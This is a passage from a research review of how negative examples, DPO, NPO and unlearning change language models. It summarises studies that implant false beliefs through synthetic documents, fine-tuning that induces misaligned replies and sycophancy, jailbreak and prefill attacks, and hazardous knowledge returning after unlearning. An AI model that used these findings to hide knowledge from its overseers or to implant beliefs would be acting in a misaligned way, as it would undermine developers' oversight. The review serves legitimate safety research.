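| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |

Ordinary training taught the model to repeat the new fact but not to use it, and made it lose many other facts. PropMEND adds a second network that modifies the gradient before the main model's parameters change. The researchers trained this network on thousands of earlier edits so that the updated model would correctly answer questions that depend on the new fact.

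The low scores partly reflect the benchmark, which asks about many obscure people and places that the model had no information about. On a new dataset built around familiar ones, PropMEND scored 64.0% when its second network had been trained on the same entities and kinds of fact, but 17.7% when both were unfamiliar. It had learned to carry particular kinds of fact over to their consequences, but this ability generalized much less well to other kinds.

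Training on a large amount of varied text has done better. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For each fact, the researchers generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, written as if it were true. One model learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then gave it tasks that depend on the baking temperature but don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

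Models trained this way generally used the false fact in such tasks, whereas a recent method for making targeted edits to a model's parameters failed to produce the same effect. Training on paraphrases of a single description carried over less well than training on varied documents. The model also tended to bring up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions unless the researchers marked the start of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

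Implanted facts that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A true correction may be easier to implant because it is consistent with the model's other knowledge. But successful implanting relied on tens of thousands of documents that stated the new fact and its consequences, and a list of answers to avoid contains neither.

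### Reversed questions

A model that learns "Alice's husband is Bob" often fails to complete "Bob's wife is" with "Alice". This is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues made widely known. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it as learning that A has some relation to B but failing to produce A when given B and the inverse relation. Failing to reverse a statement is an error only if the inverse is valid. "Canberra is in Australia", for example, does not imply "Australia is in Canberra".

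One possible reason for the failure is that the original sentence and the reversed question involve different unembeddings and hidden embeddings. Training on the sentence about Alice's husband raises the probability of "Bob" after text that mentions Alice, but the reversed question requires a higher probability of "Alice" after text that mentions Bob.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50% by changing only the fine-tuning data. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the reversal curse with such data, so the curse isn't an unavoidable limit of models that predict one token at a time.

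The model still failed on half of the reversed questions, and even where it succeeded, it may not have learned a single fact it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that hide parts of a sentence and have the model fill them in. Across four benchmarks, models answered reversed questions only when training had explicitly made them predict the entity being asked for. Measurements of their internal vectors suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries.

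Separate entries would also explain why NPO suppressed the Challenger facts in both directions only when Peleg and colleagues added reversed questions to the training data. Someone who wants to suppress a false claim in both directions should therefore train on both.

### Errors of the same kind

Developers usually want to reduce a whole class of errors, such as insults or invented facts, but can train on only a small part of it. The clearest success with negative examples comes from Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They used DPO with about 24,600 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, all in English, then tested the models in 17 languages with prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, and a prompt counted against the model if any continuation was toxic.

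For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of such prompts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The researchers think this drop was proportionally smaller because they trained less than 2% of the parameters in their larger models. The models' text also became somewhat less fluent.

The correction carried over because the model used some of the same neurons for different languages. Li and colleagues identified 36 neurons in mGPT, out of nearly 200,000, that responded to toxic prompts in many languages and made toxic words more likely. Manually reducing these neurons' activity lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English text had also reduced their activity in every language, although what the neurons encode may remain in the model.

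This result does not extend to every kind of unsafe answer. Earlier studies found that training a model to refuse malicious requests in English carried over poorly to other languages. The difference may arise because refusing requires the model to recognise a dangerous request, whereas toxic text can be reduced by making certain words less likely.

Results for sycophancy are more mixed. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions from three datasets, in which the user says they favour a wrong answer, and tested them on a separate dataset, MMLU. With DPO, the preferred response was the model's own answer to the question without the user's hint, and the rejected response was its answer with the hint. A second method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), used SFT on the preferred response alone.

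BCT reduced flattery on the new questions in every model without lowering general knowledge scores. DPO was extremely effective on the smallest model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, but did worse than any other method on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only large commercial model in the study. The correction therefore didn't need a negative example to carry over to new questions, and on the most capable model the negative example may have done harm. Wang and colleagues also found through probing that DPO's negative updates affect unfamiliar prompts differently early and late in training, so the length of training could matter here too.

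For invented facts, the evidence comes from cleaning up positive examples instead of penalising bad ones. The main source, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), trained models on biographies, plots or medical text after filtering out doubtful statements. Models that became more accurate in one of these domains also became more accurate in the others, but they included less detail and declined to answer more often. Removing statements at random also improved accuracy, though by less, so part of what carried over was probably a tendency to say less.

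### Corrections that make other errors worse

A correction can also spread to situations in which it is the wrong response. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model against one problem at a time and tested it on four:

- flattery, measured relative to the untrained model;
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals;
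- replies that resemble distress after a user repeatedly rejects the model's work, scored from 0 to 10;
- prefilled answers, where an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply to a harmful request.

Like BCT, the training taught the model to respond to a manipulative prompt as it would to a plain one. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Trained against | Flattery | Jailbreaks | Distressed replies | Prefilled answers |
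|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Flattery | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Distressed replies | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against jailbreaks cut flattery by more than half, although it included no examples of flattery. But training against distressed replies raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues argue that a correction carries over when both problems call for the same behaviour. Resisting a jailbreak and avoiding flattery both require the model to ignore misleading pressure. Training against distressed replies teaches the model to stay calm and helpful, which is a good response to an impatient user but a bad one to a dangerous request.

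This explanation fits most of the table, but the data come from a single model, and the training against flattery used a different version of the method from the other two. Training against jailbreaks also failed to reduce jailbreaks in this model, so its effect on flattery can't be a by-product of reducing them.

Changing a model's factual answers can affect its unrelated behaviour. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers to arithmetic problems, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to nonsensical. They asked it unrelated open-ended questions and counted the replies that a judge model classified as misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to human interests. The share rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. Training on wrong answers to trivia,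 cooking and sports questions produced the same pattern, while training on correct answers did not.

In a second experiment, which was closer to an ordinary correction, the researchers trained the model to state a false outcome for one of 12 recent news events at a time. Misalignment was highest when the model stated the new version but its internal vectors still favoured the old one. Across the 12 events, the correlation between misalignment and this mismatch was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

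The wording of the training data also mattered. In one version, the researchers told the model generating the data to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. In the other, they described a world in which the outcome was true. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from training a model to say what it does not believe. The evidence is mostly correlational, though comparing two versions of the same fact strengthens it.

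The risk is not limited to deliberate lies, because a true correction can contradict what a model learned if the world has changed since its original training. Supporting text that makes the new fact believable should help, as it did in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used only positive examples, so they don't show whether penalising an answer the model already treats as true has the same effect.

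### Predicting how far a correction will reach

If influence depends on similar gradients, we should be able to estimate it before training. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity between the gradient for an edited fact and the gradient for each related fact. In GPT-2 XL and a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, related facts with more similar gradients were more likely to change correctly, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

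Two statements with opposite meanings can also have similar gradients. After both models were edited to say that the actor Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" after both. By the same reasoning, training against "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is" could lower its probability after "The capital of Australia is not", where "Sydney" is a correct answer.

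When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the edited models tended to repeat "Syria". The edited fact's gradient was closer to the gradient for "Syria" than to the gradient for "Arabic". In a model that handles both English and Chinese, gradients for the same fact in the two languages showed almost no similarity, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

Li and colleagues found a simpler predictor for toxicity, which was how reliably mGPT's internal vectors could match a sentence in another language to its English translation. English training reduced toxicity more in languages with better matches (correlation 0.73). Toxicity fell most in Spanish, Dutch and other languages close to English, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's original training.

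The most systematic evidence comes from *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026). Mehri and Schütze assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and taught models the animals for some places, using sentences about emblems in an invented novel. They tested whether a model that learns Paris has the crab also assigns the crab to Munich. Because the training never mentions continents, the model can do this only by using what it already knows about where the cities are.

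The researchers repeated this with 70 kinds of fact and 11 models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but how well the training generalized to new subjects varied widely. The best predictor of generalization was whether a linear probe, a simple classifier, could predict the original fact from the model's internal vector for the subject before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could state the original fact, the number of examples and answers, and how common the subjects were in training text.

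The result is unsurprising, because if a model's vectors for European cities point in similar directions, an update made for Paris will also change the answer for Munich. The result also means that a model can store a fact without being able to build on it. Mehri and Schütze taught models new answers and did not suppress old ones. If suppression works the same way, training a model not to name Sydney, Toronto and Istanbul as capitals would help with Auckland only if the model's vectors already distinguish capitals from largest cities.

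Whether correcting one error also reduces a related one may depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect flattery about facts and flattery about opinions, then tested each probe on the other kind. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, and each probe scored above 0.90 on its own kind. Switching to the other kind lowered the score by 0.06 to 0.07 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 0.22 to 0.30 in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Training against one kind of flattery therefore seems more likely to reduce the other in Gemma than in Llama, though a probe's ability to detect flattery doesn't show how training would change it.

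These measures are better at predicting where a correction will help than where it will do damage. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and changes to facts that an edit should have left alone. A developer who trains a model not to name Sydney as Australia's capital can use gradients to judge which paraphrases the correction will probably reach, but still has to check afterwards that the model names Sydney as Australia's largest city.

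## Does a suppressed completion stay stored in the model?

A model that has stopped naming Sydney as Australia's capital may have lost the false association, or may still store it without it affecting the answer. Both models would pass the same test questions. The difference matters most for passwords, private facts and dangerous knowledge, which developers want to remove from the model completely. With an ordinary factual error, the main worry is that it will return.

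### Why avoiding an output can require storing it

A model that has never seen a certain 16-letter password should give each correct letter a probability of about 1 in 26 wherever the password might appear. To push this password far below that level without affecting other passwords, training must change the parameters in a way that distinguishes it from all the others, so the penalty teaches the model the password.

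If a completion starts well above chance, training can make it less likely without storing anything new. For example, if a model answers "Sydney" 70% of the time when asked for Australia's capital, weakening the link between Sydney and "capital" would lower that figure. A penalty can therefore remove information or add it, depending on the completion's initial probability and how far training lowers it.

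The loss doesn't reward removing a stored completion, because it depends only on the model's output probabilities. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove how far a model's outputs can diverge from the information it stores. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden embedding is 1 when earlier layers have linked the country in the prompt to Sydney, and −1 when they have linked it to Melbourne. The unembedding values for that coordinate are 2 for Sydney, −2 for Melbourne and 0 for Canberra, so a coordinate of 1 raises Sydney's logit by 2 and lowers Melbourne's by 2. If training changes all three values to 0, the coordinate no longer affects the output. The same happens if all three become 2, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. In both cases the coordinate still records the city.

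In general, the information that the output contains about the stored fact is at most ε² times the variance of a hidden coordinate across facts, where ε measures how unequally the coordinate affects the logits. The information in the hidden embedding has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the unembeddings. The output can therefore contain no information about the fact while the hidden embedding contains an arbitrarily large amount.

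This proves only that suppression without removal is possible, but there is evidence that training produces it. In classifiers, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that unlearning mainly changed the weights of the final layer and left the internal vectors for the forgotten classes in place. For language models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder on the internal vectors at each layer, using some of the questions a model was supposed to have unlearned, and tested it on the rest. On three benchmarks, much of the information remained after several unlearning methods. For example, a model trained with NPO answered 2004 when asked what year a television presenter had hosted a stag party, while the decoder three layers below the top gave the correct year, 2005.

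A decoder's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model would ever use it. Some probes detect only a sign that text was memorised, not the text itself. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a probe could still detect this sign with 93% accuracy in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters after NPO, even though NPO had more than doubled the model's perplexity on other text.

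### Passwords a model saw only as mistakes

The password example comes from *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023). Roger tested whether a model, Pythia-160M, could learn a string from penalties alone and later produce it. Each password was a sequence of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26, preceded by the prefix "regular" or "reverse".

| Kind of password | Number | After "regular" | After "reverse" |
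|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8,192 in phase 1 | rewarded | never shown |
| Useful negatives | 2,432 | penalised | rewarded in phase 3 |
| Held-out negatives | 128 | penalised | never shown |

Training had three phases:

1. Roger fine-tuned the model on random passwords after "regular", until it gave each of the 26 tokens about the same probability.
2. DPO then trained the model to prefer random passwords to the negative ones after "regular". Each negative password occurred 60 times, and the model learned to give all of them extremely low probabilities. Roger froze the second half of the network in this phase, so that whatever the model memorised would be usable in other contexts.
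3. Finally, Roger fine-tuned the model to produce the useful negatives after "reverse", while continuing the DPO training and the training on random passwords.

The experiment tested whether the model would also produce the held-out negatives after "reverse", though no training example had ever rewarded them. At their highest point in phase 3, they were 13% more likely than chance on average over eight runs. If there were no real effect, a difference this large would occur less than once in 3,000 times. Picking the highest point could inflate the figure, but random passwords measured the same way stayed slightly below chance.

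The 13% increase is an average per token, so it raises the probability of a correct token from 3.8% to about 4.3%. A whole 16-token password becomes about seven times as likely as chance, but there are more than 10²² possible passwords, so the model would still almost never write out the correct one. The effect was also temporary, peaking in the middle of phase 3.

The effect appeared in only some of the Pythia models, and only when held-out passwords made up less than 25% of the negative ones. Without the prefixes, or without freezing part of the network, the held-out passwords never rose above chance.

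The experiment's least realistic feature is phase 3, which rewards 95% of the penalised passwords in another context. The model had to extend a rule from those to the remaining 5%. Roger suggests a more natural case, in which penalised code contains a correct function that the model has seen nowhere else. Later training that rewards correct code would then favour using that function. This is plausible, but neither the experiment nor the other work discussed here demonstrates it. Roger also distinguishes the effect from ordinary jailbreaks, which usually recover behaviour the model had learned before the penalty.

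The evidence that penalties can store information is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaks out. To push 2,560 arbitrary strings far below chance, the model had to memorise something about them, regardless of what happened in phase 3. A developer can easily avoid the risk by replacing real passwords and addresses in negative examples with invented ones.

### What DPO changes inside a model

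Toxic language is a more typical target, because the model has learned it from its original training data. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-2 medium before and after DPO. Each of the model's 24 layers has a feed-forward block with 4,096 neurons. When a neuron activates, it adds a fixed vector to the model's running computation, scaled by the strength of the activation. The researchers trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then picked out the 128 neurons whose vectors pointed most closely in the probe's direction. Many of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely.

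DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the parameters barely changed. Every set of weights, including the vectors that promoted toxic words, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the input to the toxic neurons, making them activate less. Lee, Bai and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic vectors. To check this, they made seven neurons respond more readily, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

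Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this explanation incomplete. In four pre-DPO models, they set the activations of chosen neurons to their post-DPO values. If the toxic neurons explained the drop in toxicity, changing only those neurons should have reproduced it.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
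|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the improvement in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in the other models. Most of the improvement came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the computation away from toxicity, and the rest moved it towards toxicity. The four groups in the last column contain the neurons that moved it away, including many that had never promoted toxic words but opposed them more strongly after training. Changing only these groups left out the neurons that moved it towards toxicity, which explains how the score could fall below DPO's own in two models.

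The later group explains the suppression differently but agrees that DPO leaves the original vectors almost intact. Both groups think this is probably because DPO penalises departures from the reference model. Small weight changes alone don't prove that the old behaviour survives, since small changes were enough to suppress it. The better evidence is that a small intervention made GPT-2 toxic again.

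### Gradient ascent and NPO on invented authors

Plain gradient ascent has no reference model to limit it, so it can change a model much more. The usual test is TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget some. Because the authors are invented, a separate model fine-tuned only on the others shows how a model would answer if it had never learned about the forgotten ones.

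Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared an unlearned seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with this reference model. They measured forget quality, which is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models' outputs. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference.

When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. With 5% or 10%, forget quality never reached 0.05. General ability fell to zero, and the answers turned to gibberish. The brief success makes sense because, as gradient ascent lowers the probability of the true answers, it passes through the level that a model never trained on them would assign. Further training lowers the probability below that level, which makes the two models easy to tell apart again.

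NPO, which pushes an answer down less as it becomes less likely, kept its forget quality steady. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, in a simple classifier, the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. When combined with ordinary training on the authors the model should remember, NPO was the only method that passed the test at 10% while largely preserving general ability. It also passed at 50% and 90% after the researchers adjusted the balance between NPO and the ordinary training.

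To their surprise, the ordinary training improved forgetting as well as general ability, up to a point. They suggest that it preserves the usual sentence patterns, so NPO acts on the facts instead. The model then answers fluently but with the wrong details, as a model never trained on those facts would.

These results set a high standard for the outputs, but they give little evidence about storage or about indirect questions like those of Peleg and colleagues. TOFU's facts also come from a short round of fine-tuning, so they may be easier to forget than what a model learned from many sources in its original training.

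### What returns after further training

If training had removed a fact, later training on something unrelated should not restore it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, tested this with six ordinary tasks, including school mathematics, sorting news by topic and judging the sentiment of film reviews. NPO lowered a score for word-for-word memory of BBC news articles from 58.40 to 2.53. Fine-tuning on one of the six tasks, a set of common-sense puzzles about pronouns, raised it back to 57.27.

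Recovery was less complete on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The table shows the share of questions models answered correctly, so lower is better. RMU pushes the internal vectors for unwanted material towards a random direction instead of using a negative gradient on outputs. The last column averages over three points during each of the six tasks.

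| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | During later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, NPO | 64% | 48% | 53% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 64% | 32% | 58% |
| Zephyr 7B, NPO with ILU | 64% | 44% | 44% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU with ILU | 64% | 32% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 72% | 27% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO with ILU | 72% | 27% | 30% |

NPO lost about 30% of its effect in both models, and RMU lost about 80%, so acting on internal vectors, as RMU does, doesn't guarantee a lasting result. The researchers added ILU, which also trains on an unrelated task during unlearning so that the model ends near a point where further training on that task would change it little. ILU also protected against later training on the other tasks. It gave less protection when the later training used some of the forgotten material. The score then rose from 32% to 46% for RMU with ILU, while RMU alone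 went all the way back to 64%.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports the same weakness in gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and RMU. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, restored the unlearned knowledge in most of the models.

Researchers disagree about which kinds of later training are most likely to restore suppressed knowledge. *BLUR* (2025) found that more of the knowledge returned when the new data were closer to it in topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* objects that the datasets differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the difference disappeared. Meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much knowledge about Harry Potter as text about the books did.

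The same paper used TOFU to compare the effects of topic and sentence form. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on other facts about the forgotten authors brought back none of their names, but training instead on questions of the same form about different authors soon brought them back. This fits the earlier finding that unlearning mostly suppresses the sentence template in which a name appears. It also suggests rewriting the unwanted questions in many different forms before unlearning. With such varied data, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps. General ability also suffered less, and the overlap between the model's answers about the remaining authors and the reference answers rose from 0.10 to 0.41 on a scale up to 1.

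*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for how forgotten facts can return even when the new training data doesn't contain them. If the gradients of the new text align more closely with outputs that express the old knowledge than with outputs that avoid it, ordinary training makes the old outputs more likely. The theory covers knowledge from fine-tuning but not knowledge from a model's original training, which matters more in practice.

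### Methods that remove more

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that outputs are the wrong target for unlearning, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model on only the English text. The second model represents perfect unlearning of Korean because it never learned any. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

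When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Its outputs were already as good as negative examples could have made them, so the difference lay in what its parameters still contained. A third model, which started from random parameters and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The results were similar when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

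This suggests unlearning first and then training a fresh model to copy the result (distillation). The new model learns only from the old model's behavior, so it has no access to knowledge the old model stores but doesn't express. With three unlearning methods, distillation made the unwanted ability much slower to return, in some cases nearly as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. It worked less well when the unlearning had been poor, as with RMU on arithmetic.

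Training a fresh model is expensive. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's parameters and repairs it by distillation:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) θ(unlearned) + αβN,

where N is random noise and β sets its scale. With α at 0, nothing changes. Larger values erase more of what the parameters store but require more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60 to 80% of the computing cost, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data. That is still close to the cost of building the model again. The extra cost is smaller for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one, as many do. Most of the tests used very small models, and it isn't clear how well the results carry over to the largest ones.

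Methods that use less compute remove less of the unwanted information. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, trains decoders to find this information at several layers and trains the model so that the decoders fail. After the model was trained again on some of the forgotten news articles, its word-for-word memory was 61% lower than with an earlier method built to resist such training, but its knowledge of the articles' content was only 19% lower. On WMDP, a method called TAR withstood later training as well as ILU, but took 124 hours to train, compared with two hours for ILU and 15 minutes for NPO alone.

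The most direct solution is to leave the material out of the original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that such filtering gives openly released models safeguards that resist tampering. A filtered model can still learn the material from new text, as the English-only model eventually could with Korean, but it has no hidden knowledge of the material to speed up the learning. Filtering requires finding the unwanted material throughout the training data, which Lee, Foote and colleagues consider often infeasible at scale. The developer must also know before training begins what the model should not learn, so filtering can't correct an error that users discover after release.

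## What can a model learn from wrong answers without being pushed away from them?

A developer can keep unwanted text in the training data and mark it as wrong, instead of filtering it out or penalising it. Ordinary training raises the probability of every token it is given, including those in the wrong answer, so the outcome depends on what the model learns from the mark.

Suppose a developer trains the Australian model on the text "Common mistake: Sydney". "Sydney" becomes more likely after "Common mistake:", but the model also becomes more likely to write "Common mistake:" in the first place. The overall chance of an error is

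P(error) = P(mark) × P(error | mark) + P(no mark) × P(error | no mark).

If the model writes the mark in 40% of its answers, and names Sydney in 95% of those and 70% of the rest, it names Sydney in 80% of its answers overall. Stopping the model from writing the mark only lowers this to 70%. To lower it further, training must also change what the model answers when there is no mark.

### Code marked "DO NOT USE"

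Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on code with security holes. In one version of the data, the code carried warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". Enkhbayar then asked for new code of the kinds where these holes are common, such as database queries and logins.

| Training text, mixed with clean code | Outputs with vulnerable code | Outputs with a warning |
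|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code, no warning | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code with a warning | 76.7% | 100% |
| Descriptions of vulnerabilities, no code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing mentions, as in fiction or news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The paper doesn't state how many outputs each figure is based on. All six rates for vulnerable code are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 outputs per row, although the 12% doesn't fit. If there were 30 outputs per row, the increase from 16.7% to 76.7% is far too large to be chance. But the warning's own effect could range from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 14, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings make no difference. The increases in the rows for descriptions and passing mentions could be chance.

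The last column matters more than the small difference between 83.3% and 76.7%. The model trained on warnings wrote a warning every time (P(mark) = 1), so the experiment never measured what the model would do without the mark. It had learned to write vulnerable code with a warning attached, as in its training text. Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what tends to follow a context, not why it appeared there.

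Enkhbayar also found that the same internal features were active in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model when it wrote vulnerable code with and without a warning. This is unsurprising, since the model was writing flawed code in both cases, but Enkhbayar takes it to mean that the model can't separate warning about a flaw from producing it.

This small study has one author and covers one kind of task, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. For example, a later test of different prompts starts from a rate of 7%, with no explanation of why it isn't closer to 77%. The study is good evidence that a warning label doesn't make bad examples safe to train on, but weak evidence about marks in general.

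### Tags that the developer controls

Conditional training also tags bad text, but the developer chooses which tag to put in the model's input when generating text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small, 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated every sentence, or every line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. They used the ordinary training loss, so the models learned to imitate both kinds of text, each after its own tag.

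The researchers generated text by starting from the "good" tag. According to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), they set the probability of the "bad" tag to zero so the model could not switch to the other kind of text. The outputs had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after standard training.

Korbak and colleagues compared this tagging method with filtering and unlikelihood training. Filtering was often nearly as effective, but on two of the three tasks, avoiding personal data and following a Python style guide, it reduced general ability more than any other method. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity well and made the model by far the most resistant to prompts designed to provoke it, but it helped only slightly on the other two tasks. Tags worked best when the model saw them from the start of training. The personal-data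 score, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags in only the second half, and 0.0023 with tags in only the last tenth.

These models had seen a great deal of good text after the "good" tag, and the developer always had them generate from that tag. Enkhbayar's data had no mark for good code, and whether a warning appeared depended on the model's own predictions. A simple test would be to block the warning in Enkhbayar's model and see whether the code improved. The two studies also differ in model size, task and stage of training, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the marks.

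Conditional training has limits too. When another model searched for prompts that would cause bad outputs, the trained model's scores kept getting worse over ten rounds without levelling off.

### A second model that learns the mistakes

A developer can also keep the wrong answers in a separate model. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to science questions and another copy on incorrect ones. Both copies received ordinary SFT. To answer a multiple-choice question, the researchers scored each option by

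log p₁(answer) − log p₂(answer),

where p₁ is the probability under the first copy and p₂ the probability under the second. The best option is the one with the highest ratio p₁/p₂. The next table uses the usual starting probabilities for the first copy and invented ones for the second.

| Answer | Copy trained on right answers | Copy trained on wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
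| Canberra | 0.20 | 0.03 | 6.7 |
| Melbourne | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Perth | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The first copy alone would choose Sydney. The ratio favours Canberra because the second copy has learned that Sydney is a typical wrong answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 60% before training and 66% after SFT on correct answers. Adding the second copy, trained on wrong answers, raised the score to 81%. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which took only eight more updates, added nearly 15 percentage points, while each doubling of the correct answers added less than one point on average. The method worked about as well when the untrained model replaced the first copy, so most of the gain came from the wrong answers. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed for the test, so those facts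 must already have been in the model.

The second copy learned most from plausible mistakes, but training it on answers copied from an unrelated benchmark still raised the score to about 70%. This may be because a copy trained on unrelated answers learns to ignore the question, so dividing by the probability it gives an answer corrects for phrases that are common whatever the question. The second copy may also learn how test writers phrase wrong options, which would help on the benchmark but not elsewhere.

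In Deng and colleagues' GRPO experiments, penalizing near misses made correct answers less likely. That can't happen here because the wrong answers never change the first copy.

The ratio is suited to choosing between answers but not to writing them, because it ignores how likely an answer is to begin with. If the first copy gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.00001 as the capital of Australia and the second gives it 0.0000001, its ratio is 100, far higher than Canberra's. "Thursday" would never be an option on a multiple-choice test, but a model writing freely compares tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and some will have a high ratio by chance. Hamdan and Yuret therefore suggest using the method to check existing answers, for example to detect invented facts.

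### Wrong reasoning with no mark at all

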